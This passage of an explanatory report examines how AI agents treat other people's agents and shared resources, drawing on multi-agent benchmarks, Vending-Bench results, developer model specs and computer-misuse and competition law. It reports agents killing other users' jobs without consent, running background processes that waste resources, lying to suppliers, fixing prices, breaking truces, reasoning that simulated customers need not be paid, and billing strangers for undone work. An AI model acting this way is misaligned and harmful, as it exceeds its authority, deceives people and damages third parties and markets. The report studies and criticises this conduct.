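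| Setting | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | Opus 5: 64%; Sonnet 5: 32% | Opus 5: 30%; Sonnet 5: 12% |
| Queue for merging code | Value of merged changes, compared with the best possible | Opus 5: 92%; Sonnet 5: 93% | Opus 5: 81%; Sonnet 5: 78% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5: 84%; Sonnet 5: 74% | Opus 5: 71%; Sonnet 5: 65% |
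| Group food order or trip | One user's stated request honoured | About twice as often as with separate agents | About half as often |

The computing budget produced the largest gap. Four to sixteen researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs, and all the agents drew on one overnight allowance of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that models read and write. In one scenario the jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the allowance was 100 million. Without messages, the agents reached only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

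Larger teams had problems besides overuse. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Lower scores in large teams were also associated with spending tokens on jobs that never finished, which happens when all the agents start jobs without yielding to each other.

Some agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent to free up resources. The GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. This complicates the view that agents should leave each other's work alone, because a group may get more done when someone stops the less valuable jobs.

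But the score measures the total value of finished work, and a user whose job is stopped has still lost it without being asked. A lead agent is also a better way for the group to get the benefit. When the researchers added one to the Claude teams to decide which jobs mattered most, the teams did better at every size, even when the lead could only give advice. Stopping a job under an agreed lead is quite different from one agent killing another's job because it judges its own more important.

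The comparison somewhat favors the coordinator, which sees every user's request from the start. Colleagues might accept a single agent for everyone, but Amal and Beth, who want the same shoes, probably wouldn't. The researchers also warn that shared workspaces may have no lead. Their results are therefore better evidence of the harm poor coordination causes than of what strangers should do about it.

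A platform can fix some failures without putting anyone in charge. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but in a third to a half of runs it ordered before the message had reached the text it was working from. When the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's previously failed runs honoured the request, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the block. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 62% and 30%. More messaging doesn't always help, though. In the clinic, where agents also shared patient notes, Opus 5 did better without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%) on comparable runs.

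### Using up a stranger's machine

An agent can also waste its own principal's resources because somebody else asked it to. This happened several times in the trial by Shapira and colleagues. Before the emails that knocked out the server, a researcher who didn't own the agents asked two of them to remember all their conversations. Each kept a file that grew with every exchange, and the owner got no warning that the files were taking up more and more storage.

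Another agent was asked to keep updating a file and watch it for changes. It started two background programs that would run indefinitely and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, the agent correctly warned of wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill. But it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

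In a third case, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages and always ask a follow-up question. In a February 2026 preprint, the researchers reported that the exchange lasted nine days or more, but they later said it lasted about an hour before the agents ended it themselves. One of the agents had also set up a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

These are single cases and the sums were small, but they show an ordinary way waste can build up, when an agent finishes a short task and leaves a permanent process running. Another agent in the same trial showed restraint when asked to check its files until nothing changed. It checked at increasing intervals for about three minutes and then stopped.

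### Public websites and robots.txt

A *crawler*, a program that collects web pages in bulk, can overload a site even when all its requests succeed and no errors prompt it to slow down. It may request thousands of rarely visited pages that the server has to assemble one by one, whereas human visitors mostly view a few popular pages that the server can keep ready. The site's owner pays for the extra capacity, and pages load more slowly for other visitors.

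Many sites publish a file called *robots.txt*, which lists the parts of the site that crawlers should stay out of. The file can name particular crawlers, and some sites use it to request a pause between visits. Following the file is a convention, so a crawler can ignore it or give a false name. Overloading a site may still have legal consequences, whatever the file contains.

The convention was made for bulk collection, so it is less clear what it requires of an agent that opens one page at its user's request. Amal's agent resembles a human visitor when it looks at one pair of shoes. If it downloads the whole catalogue to compare prices, it is doing a crawler's work and should follow a crawler's rules. The shop cares about the total load, and a million agents that each fetch a few pages may create as much load as one large crawler.

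### What a considerate agent would do by default

While capacity is plentiful, an agent may take as much as its task needs, within the service's limits. When capacity runs short, it should take no more than a fair share. It often won't know how many others are waiting, so it has to rely on signs such as refusals, slow replies and a shrinking quota.

Amal's agent should look up the shop's limits and its robots.txt before it starts, and use one account under a true name. It should check the stock only as often as an answer could change what it does next. If the shop offers to send an alert when the shoes arrive, the agent doesn't need to poll. After a refusal, it should wait as long as the shop asks. If the shop gives no time, the agent should wait longer after each refusal and vary the delay randomly. In either case, it should stop after a few tries. When the task is over, it should end every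 background program it started.

Amal usually loses little from this kind of restraint. In the job-queue flood, almost every request achieved nothing for the agent that sent it. But sometimes an agent that waits its turn may miss the last pair of shoes. In such cases, Amal's agent can tell Amal about the delay, ask the shop for a higher limit, or pay for faster service where the provider sells it. Lee and colleagues note that Azure, Google and AWS all sell priority access to their language models. Paying openly for priority may favour richer users, but unlike using ten false accounts, it is something the provider has agreed to and can plan for.

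If Beth's agent floods the shop with requests anyway, Amal's agent shouldn't do the same. That would slow the shop further for everyone, including Amal, and give Beth's agent a reason to send even more. Amal's agent can report the problem to the shop, which can see both agents' traffic and limit the one causing the trouble.

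## In a market, where does competition end and sabotage begin?

Agents that share a queue mostly need to show restraint. In a market, owners want their agents to try to win, and one agent's win is often another's loss. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), the economist Edward Lazear worked out when a contest gives people a reason to damage their rivals as well as to work harder.

### Why pay by rank invites sabotage

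Lazear was writing about colleagues who compete for a promotion. In the simplest version of his model, two workers each decide how hard to work and how much to sabotage the other. Whoever has the higher output, which also depends on luck, gets the better-paid job.

The model also fits two agents. Suppose Amal and Beth each own a vending machine in the same building and let an agent run it, and the landlord pays a bonus to the owner whose machine takes more money over the year. Measure an agent's effort by the dollars it adds to its own machine's takings, and its sabotage by the dollars it removes from the other machine's. Amal's lead over Beth is then:

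(Amal's agent's effort + its sabotage) − (Beth's agent's effort + its sabotage) + luck

Sabotage that lowers a rival's output by a dollar widens an agent's lead as much as effort that raises the agent's own output by a dollar. An agent that cares only about the bonus therefore has no reason other than cost to prefer effort to sabotage.

How far an agent will go depends on how much more it gets for winning than for losing. Suppose the winner gets a $1,000 bonus and, when the contest is close, each extra dollar of lead raises an agent's chance of winning by 0.05 percentage points. That dollar of lead is worth 50 cents to the agent (0.0005 × $1,000). Each agent will work harder until another dollar of takings would cost it more than 50 cents, and will add sabotage until another dollar of damage to its rival would cost it more than that. A $2,000 bonus raises both limits to $1, so sabotage that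 costs 80 cents per dollar of damage becomes worth doing.

If the two agents are equally able, their sabotage cancels out. If each destroys $200 of the other's takings, Amal and Beth lose $400 between them, and each agent still has an even chance of the bonus. But whichever agent stopped first would fall behind.

Lazear concluded that fairly equal pay can make sense where colleagues can easily hurt each other, although a smaller pay gap also gives them less reason to work hard. A penalty for sabotage doesn't have that drawback, as long as someone can detect the sabotage. Having more rivals also discourages sabotage, because if Amal's agent cripples one of seven competing machines, the other six gain too.

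Abolishing the bonus would not remove the temptation completely. Even an agent that cares only about its own takings would gain indirectly from damaging Beth's machine, because the two machines share customers and some of them will buy from Amal's when Beth's is empty.

### From undercutting to disabling

The test from the shoe shop also works for vending machines. We can check whether a move by Amal's agent would still be profitable if Beth's agent could buy, stock and sell as well as before.

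Undercutting passes this test. If Amal's agent sells water for $1.50 and Beth's charges $2, Beth loses customers, but her agent can win them back by cutting its price. The case is more doubtful if Amal's agent sells below cost for months to drive Beth out and then raises its prices, because those losses pay off only if she leaves. A price below cost doesn't prove such a plan, though, since the agent may be selling off crisps that are about to expire.

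Outbidding also counts as competition. If both agents want the spot by the entrance and Amal's agent offers more rent, the landlord gains and Beth can still sell from another floor.

Whether buying up stock counts as sabotage depends on the quantity and the reason. Suppose a wholesaler has 200 cans of cola and Amal's machine can sell about 80 before the next delivery. Buying 100 is ordinary caution. If Amal's agent buys all 200, most of the extra 100 are useful to Amal only because Amal's competitor Beth can't have them. The agent might have an innocent reason, such as expecting a heatwave, so a fair judge would need to know how much it expected to sell.

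Telling the wholesaler that Beth doesn't pay her bills, when she does, is sabotage, because Amal gains from the lie only if the wholesaler treats Beth worse. Inventing a cheaper quote from another wholesaler to get a discount is also dishonest, but it harms the wholesaler who grants the discount, and Beth's agent can still do everything it could do before.

A threat to cut off supply is harder to judge. Suppose Amal's agent buys in bulk and resells some of the stock to Beth. The agent has no general duty to supply a competitor, so it may ask for a higher price and stop selling if her agent refuses. But if it threatens to stop unless Beth charges more at her own machine, it is using her dependence to keep her from competing, and the building's customers pay higher prices as a result. The threat is weaker if Beth can easily find another wholesaler, but it is still meant to limit competition.

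Impersonation is a much clearer case of sabotage. If Amal's agent writes to the wholesaler in Beth's name and cancels her order, it makes a decision that was hers to make, and Amal profits without offering anybody a better deal. The clearest case is locking Beth's agent out of its email or ending its process, because Beth was entitled to the chance to compete even if she would have lost.

Selling below cost or buying up stock can be either competition or sabotage, depending on the motive. Motives are hard to observe in people, but agents often write out their reasoning, so researchers can sometimes read the motive directly.

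### Agents with rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in business, built *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, looks for wholesalers online, orders by email and pays $2 a day for its location. Some suppliers try to exploit it, deliveries can arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. If it fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early.

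In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location, and they can email each other, trade and cooperate. Andon Labs says that each model is scored individually. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the mission in the July round as making more money than the other models. The choice of goal matters for Lazear's argument, because a model trying to come first gains from anything that hurts the leader, while one trying to build a high balance gains from a rival's trouble only through the customers they compete for.

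TechRepublic also reports, citing TechCrunch, that agents could write to a management address, but that every message got the same automatic reply and management never intervened. An agent that noticed this could conclude that misconduct carried no penalty.

The June results below come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The September results and some of the July results come from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

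| Round (2026) | Model | Result | Conduct towards rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5 | Ahead of Fable 5 | Never accepted an offer to fix prices |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Ahead of Fable 5 | Accepted offers to fix prices |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Last | Started every price-fixing deal |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Won | Broke two truces |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Behind GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six games; broke 11 truces |
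| July | Kimi K3 | Behind GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke one truce |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 on average | Did not fix prices |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 on average | Considered price-fixing about 30 times and always rejected it |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $7,930 on average | Lied to rivals; did not fix prices |

The clearest attempt to control a rival came from Fable 5, which in one run planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and then dictate his prices. Its reasoning described "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Selling to a rival is fair and may even help the rival, but this reasoning leaves little doubt that Fable 5 wanted the sales partly for the power they would give it. Andon Labs reports this as a plan, so it is evidence of what the model was willing to try, not of harm to the competitor.

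Much of the dishonesty Andon Labs describes was aimed at suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its first supplier had refused to give. The second supplier matched it. In another, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 to match a price of $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that it paid $2.45.

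These lies would have worked without damaging a competitor, so they aren't sabotage. They can still distort competition. A rival that negotiates honestly and pays $1.35 for a can has to compete with a machine whose agent lied to get the same can for $1.00.

Models could do well without behaving badly. GPT-5.5 finished ahead of Fable 5 without fixing prices. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds and won, while Opus 5 paid $8.54 across six games. GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo average in September's comparison, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. But GPT-6 Sol, which won the September Arena, lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. The models also differ in much besides honesty, and each round had only four to six games.

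Some of the better-behaved Claude models earned less than others. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model took part in fewer price cartels than earlier models and showed no deceptive or power-seeking conduct, but also performed worse. Opus 5.5, which refused every cartel, averaged $9,235 when it ran the only vending machine, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5. Neither model had a competitor to fix prices with in that setting, so refusing cartels can't explain the difference.

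The Arena is a better test of pricing, negotiation and threats over supply than of outright attacks, because its agents mainly trade, send email and manage stock. Andon Labs doesn't give them administrator rights over each other's systems, whereas the agents in Anthropic's server experiment had administrator rights over the shared backend.

### When an agent shouldn't keep its truce

In the July figures, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. To compare their trustworthiness fairly, we would also need to know how many truces each model made, because an agent that makes more deals has more to break. If Opus 5 had made 30 truces and Kimi K3 only the one it broke, Kimi K3 would have been the less reliable partner.

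What the agents had promised also matters. Many of these truces were agreements not to compete on price, so customers paid more for as long as the agents kept them. In an earlier Arena game, according to the fan site Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. If competition would have brought the standard price down to $2, customers paid an extra 50 cents for each standard item. When one seller breaks such a deal, customers can save some of that money, and the other sellers lose only profit they should not have been making.

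Breaking a price-fixing deal can still be dishonest. Suppose Amal's agent promises Beth's agent that it will hold its price at $2.50, then drops to $2.25 while telling Beth's agent that nothing has changed. Amal gains customers partly because his agent has misled Beth's into leaving its price alone. It would be better for Amal's agent to say that it will set its own prices from now on, and then do so. It shouldn't announce what those prices will be, since Beth's agent could treat the announcement as an invitation to match them.

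Refusing the deal would have been better still, and the models seem to have recognised that. Opus 5 noted at one point that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and suggested dividing the products between the sellers. Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then in the same run considered a deal that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

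Andon Labs also compared the two June Claude models in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

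Other truces deserve to be kept because they only stop the agents from damaging each other. If Amal's and Beth's agents agree to stop sending each other bogus messages, or to leave each other's deliveries alone, customers lose nothing. The agents may also trade. When Beth's machine runs out of water, Amal's agent can sell her some of Amal's surplus, which helps everyone who wants a drink. But the agents shouldn't agree to stop competing, even if the agreement looks friendly. If they divide up the products, with cola for one machine and crisps for the other, customers are left with only one seller for each.

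### Agents that get along too well

Anthropic found price-fixing in a much simpler market. In its August study, three to eight agents sold goods in a pricing game, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Each paid a wholesale price of 10. Economists call this a *Bertrand game*. In its standard form, the sellers offer identical goods and buyers go to the cheapest, so each seller has a reason to slightly undercut the others. If they play only once, the price falls to cost or very close to it.

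Agents that sell in the same market repeatedly can keep prices high by punishing any agent that undercuts the others. Suppose each unit costs 10 to supply, buyers want 100 units in each round, and three agents all charge 14. They share a profit of 400, or about 133 each. An agent that drops its price to 13.99 sells all 100 units and makes 399 that round. If the others respond by charging 10 for good, it makes nothing in later rounds.

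Let d be the chance that the game continues after each round. Keeping to the high price earns an average total of 133 / (1 − d), which is more than 399 if d is above about two-thirds. With eight agents, each earns only 50 per round, so d has to be above about seven-eighths. Larger groups should therefore find it harder to keep the price high.

Anthropic reports that agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one told the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

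Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum. Sellers that compete fiercely will also end up charging the same price, close to their cost of 10, and agents built on one model tend to make the same choices. The best evidence would be how far the matching price stayed above cost. Anthropic describes the behaviour as collusion, which implies that the price did stay above cost. Customers who pay 14 for something that cost the seller 10 are just as badly off if the sellers never exchanged a message, so blocking private channels would not be enough to protect them.

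For the sellers, this game is a prisoner's dilemma in which undercutting is the betrayal. The agents cooperated here, but in the same study's repeated prisoner's dilemma they all betrayed each other. Agents can be too hostile in one setting and too accommodating in another. Opus 5 was both in the Arena, where it took part in price-fixing in every game and broke the most truces.

Simply making agents friendlier is a flawed way to improve their behavior, because a friendlier agent might attack its rivals less but fix prices with them more. Loyalty to its owner doesn't prevent price fixing either, because a cartel raises Amal's profits, at least until someone discovers it. A non-interference norm should protect Beth's ability to compete, but not her profit if Amal's machine charges a lower price.

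### Did the models think it was only a game?

If the models knew that the suppliers and shoppers were simulated, perhaps they were just playing to win. Bluffing is part of many games, and we don't assume that a good poker player would cheat a customer. Fable 5 sometimes did know, and it reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

The Arena is only a game, which is a good reason not to use its results to estimate how often agents would lie or collude in real shops, but a less convincing reason to ignore them. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud in the simulation even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, and "it's only a game" doesn't explain why it refused that. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended on how easily somebody could detect an action, not on how much harm it would do. Alternatively, models may have learned a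 stronger aversion to anything called fraud.

Opus 5.5 may also have turned down some of those cartels because it suspected it was being tested. Dismissing the bad results on these grounds while accepting the good ones would be inconsistent.

An agent can also be wrong about whether the people it deals with are real. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300 and a computer and ran for 72 hours with the instruction to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then used the payments company Stripe to bill strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a public forum and sent them spam. Real people received these messages, whatever the agents believed. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, and the seven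 businesses earned nothing.

The victims there were strangers, not competing agents, so the trial doesn't show that the Arena's cartels or broken truces would carry over to real markets. Andon Labs has started a closer test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. In early December 2026, one business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177, while another, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. A rival has little to gain by sabotaging a business that sells so little, so the agents' conduct will be more informative if they begin to make money.

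## What do developers' rules and the law already require?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published a document on how their AI models should behave. Anthropic's explicitly discusses agents that work for other people. OpenAI's and Microsoft's apply to them less directly, through general duties about harm and human control. Older legal rules against damaging computers, interfering with contracts and excluding competitors already cover much of what agents have done to each other, though the law has no special category for these agents.

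### What Anthropic tells Claude about other people's agents

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Askell and Carlsmith, its main authors, distinguish the people Claude acts for from people whose interests it should only take into account. For example, when Claude works for Amal, it should consider Beth's interests but isn't bound by her instructions.

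The constitution gives the example of a non-principal agent that negotiates against Claude for a different person, and that may be another copy of Claude. Claude should be courteous to such an agent if it maintains basic courtesy too. Claude doesn't have to follow its instructions, and can treat it with suspicion once it is clearly adversarial or acting with ill intent. Claude should treat instructions in documents, emails and search results as information. An agent that followed this rule would not have obeyed the relay message that spread through Microsoft's internal platform.

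Because the courtesy is conditional, an agent that misjudges another agent's motives, as the agents did in Anthropic's server experiment, can withdraw it by mistake. The constitution partly guards against this, since the bad intent has to become clear first. The only response it mentions is suspicion, and a suspicious agent can check claims and refuse files without killing the other agent's process.

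Beth gets more protection from the constitution's guidance on how to treat people outside the conversation. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. So Claude may bargain hard for Amal, but it should still take Beth's interests into account, even if her agent is rude.

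To judge a possible harm, Claude should consider how likely and severe it is, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it affects, whether they consented and whether Claude would cause it directly. Most of these factors weigh against ending Beth's process. Claude would cause the harm itself, Beth hasn't agreed to it, and she may permanently lose unsaved work. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody asked it to take. That standard would apply to the attacks in the server experiment, which no user had ordered.

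Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". That seems to rule out planting code disguised as another agent's work. It is less clear whether the rule covers a misleading process name that only another program will read, because the detailed passage on deception is about false impressions in the user's mind.

Under the constitution, Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks. If it won't do part of a task, it should decline openly rather than quietly do a worse job. More generally, it should prefer raising a concern or declining to continue to intervening dramatically on its own. But Anthropic also says an unhelpful response isn't automatically safe, so an agent wouldn't be following the constitution if it abandoned Amal's task as soon as it noticed Beth's agent.

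The constitution doesn't define a fair share of a rate limit or give a procedure for agents with incompatible orders. Its passage on other agents is mostly about parties to a conversation, whereas the maths agents that killed each other's processes saw each other as entries in a list of running programs. Anthropic acknowledges that work involving several AI models raises special difficulties and expects to give more detailed guidance on it.

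### What OpenAI tells its models about side effects

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

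According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms. By implication, both values count against Amal's agent ending a process that belongs to Beth's agent, because Beth would plainly be affected and a professional administrator would not end a stranger's process without asking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already listed preventing serious harm to "users or others" as a goal.

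How firmly these rules protect Beth depends on the *chain of command*, which OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. Users can explicitly override a user-level rule but not a root-level one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level.

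As written, the new version lets Amal tell his agent not to worry about side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. He notes that the new version puts more emphasis on violations of applicable law when it explains what root-level rules are for. Amal presumably still can't authorise his agent to end Beth's process if doing so is illegal.

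Another root-level rule requires models to treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. That would disallow Claude Fable 5's excuse for skipping a payment in the vending-machine game. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule covers only *side* effects. The objection is a good one for markets, where a lie to a supplier is usually part of the plan rather than a side effect.

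OpenAI has also added a note that models should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. An agent that may not end other users' processes therefore may not start a helper agent to do it. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. Disputes between agents produce many difficult cases, such as whether to keep using a shared API after discovering that somebody else's program can no longer access it.

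### What Microsoft's draft adds

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code for its own models, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The 37-page document is about keeping humans in control, and Microsoft intends to use it in developing models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Microsoft opened the draft to public consultation, so its wording may change.

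Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's September 2026 article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement would help Beth if the server's rules forbid ending other customers' processes, because Amal's agent would then have to report failure. It would help her less if the server had no such rule.

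A duty to accept shutdown also concerns a model's own shutdown by the people responsible for it, so it gives Amal's agent no authority to shut down Beth's. One could even argue that disabling Beth's agent violates human control, since Beth is a human and she controlled the agent. But that would extend the principle, and Microsoft may have meant only control by a model's own overseers.

| Document | Other owners' agents | What counts against disabling one | What remains open |
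|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Addressed directly: courtesy, no duty to obey, suspicion if clearly hostile | Harm to third parties; stricter standard for unrequested acts | Shares of capacity; conflicting orders; agents that never talk |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | By implication | Foreseeable consequences; care for people affected; applicable law | How far a user may waive concern for side effects |
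| Microsoft's draft code | By implication | Failing a task rather than breaking rules | Places with no written rule; whose control counts |

These documents guide model training and don't give Beth a right to compensation. If Amal's agent ignores them, Beth has to rely on the law.

### Ending a program or locking an account

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to knowingly send a program, code or command and thereby intentionally cause damage, without authorisation, to a protected computer. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Damage includes any impairment to the "availability" of data, a program or a system, so killing a process can qualify even if no file is lost.

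Having administrator rights doesn't by itself make an act authorised. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an administrator deleted his employer's files and disabled its backups shortly before resigning. He argued that his job gave him the power to do this. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because his employer had given him access to the system but no permission to damage it. The agents in Anthropic's server experiment had similar powers, which alone would not have permitted them to lock out colleagues.

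Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or a program, even temporarily, or that hinder access to data. The person must know that the act is unauthorised, and must intend the impairment or be reckless about it. An act is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to decide whether it may happen nor the consent of somebody who does. On a shared server, the server's owner usually has that right, and Amal's agent can't give itself consent.

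EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to make it a crime to seriously hinder an information system or seriously damage data, if the person acts intentionally and without right. States may leave minor cases unpunished. Those would probably include killing a process that restarts within a second, but not a lockout that stops a business for a week.

### Overloading a site

A site can accept requests from the public without agreeing to accept any number of them. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. An English court held that the company's implied consent to receive email did not cover messages sent to overwhelm its system. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), an American appeals court allowed a claim that a union had damaged a company's systems by flooding them with calls and emails. It rejected a separate claim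 of unauthorised access because anyone could call or email the company.

The senders in both cases allegedly meant to cause trouble. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue were only trying to get their jobs accepted, so a similar case against their owners would be harder to prove.

American site owners can also rely on *trespass to chattels*, a civil claim for interfering with someone else's movable property. Bidder's Edge ran a site that compared auctions, and its program visited eBay about 100,000 times a day without permission, making up about 1.5% of eBay's requests. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered the company to stop despite this small share, partly because other firms would do the same if the court allowed it, and their combined load could harm eBay.

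At 100,000 visits a day, the program averaged a little over one request a second. A single agent that checks stock thirty times a second makes about 2.6 million a day, 26 times as many. Large modern sites can handle far more traffic than eBay could in 2000, but the court's worry about imitators seems more justified now that millions of people can each send an agent.

California's Supreme Court later narrowed the claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, and Intel lost because the messages neither damaged its computers nor threatened to impair them. To win on this ground in California, a shop that dislikes Amal's agent therefore needs evidence that the agent's traffic burdens its system, or would do so if others behaved the same way.

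### Spoiling somebody else's deal

Interference doesn't always stop a computer from working. If Amal's agent tricks a wholesaler into cancelling Beth's order, the law on wrongful interference with contracts fits better than the law on hacking.

In California, Beth would have to prove that she had a valid contract, that the defendant knew about it and intended to disrupt it, and that the disruption cost her money. Making the contract more expensive or burdensome to perform can count as disruption. If she only expects to sign a contract, she must also show that the interference was wrongful for some other reason, such as fraud. Otherwise, a seller who won a customer with a lower price might have to compensate a competitor who lost the sale.

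California and England treat side effects differently. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), California's Supreme Court accepted that a defendant can have the necessary intent without wanting to interfere, if they know interference is substantially certain to follow. In *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords held that the English claims require the defendant to have intended the loss as an end or as a means to an end, so foreseeing it isn't enough. An owner who learns that an agent is blocking a competitor's deliveries and lets it continue is therefore at greater risk in California.

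### Excluding competitors and fixing prices

Competition law mainly deals with powerful firms and with agreements between competitors. Section 2 of the US Sherman Act forbids acquiring or keeping a monopoly through exclusionary conduct, and attempting to do so when success is dangerously likely. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty on economic law forbids dominant firms from abusing their position. Amal's single vending machine gives him no such power, so sabotaging Beth's machine wouldn't normally break either rule, though it may break other rules.

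Sabotage by a dominant firm can violate antitrust law. In *Conwood v. United States Tobacco* (2002), the dominant American seller of moist snuff had removed and destroyed a rival's display racks in shops. An appeals court upheld an award that came to about $1.05 billion after the automatic tripling of damages. A dominant company whose agents systematically deleted competitors' listings could face a similar claim.

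Price-fixing is unlawful even between small sellers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibit it, and they apply to a deal agents make by email if a court can attribute it to the firms they work for. The agreed minimum prices in Anthropic's pricing game would be a clear example if the sellers were real companies. Matching prices are much harder to challenge in court if the sellers had no contact, because the law generally requires some kind of agreement or coordination.

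Ignoring an unlawful proposal can also be risky. In *Eturas* (2016), a booking system shared by travel agencies in Lithuania sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined the scheme unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the scheme or rebutted the presumption with other evidence, such as regularly giving discounts above the cap. An agent that receives an offer to fix prices should therefore refuse it plainly and tell its owner.

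### May a shop refuse a customer's agent?

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon is trying to keep agents chosen by its own customers out of its store. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose built-in agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued in a federal court in California in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar state law.

Amazon alleged that Comet's agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity released an update within a day to get around a technical block. Amazon argued that agents should identify themselves and respect a site's decision to exclude them. Perplexity replied that its agent only does what the customer could do by hand, with the customer's permission. It also accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing shoppers its advertisements.

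The main legal question is whose permission matters. Amal can decide who uses his password, but the account is on Amazon's computers. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) favours Amazon. Power Ventures had used people's Facebook accounts with their consent. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, held that the company lost authorisation once Facebook told it to stop. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the same court thought that collecting data from pages open to everyone was probably not access without authorisation, which helps agents that stay on public pages.

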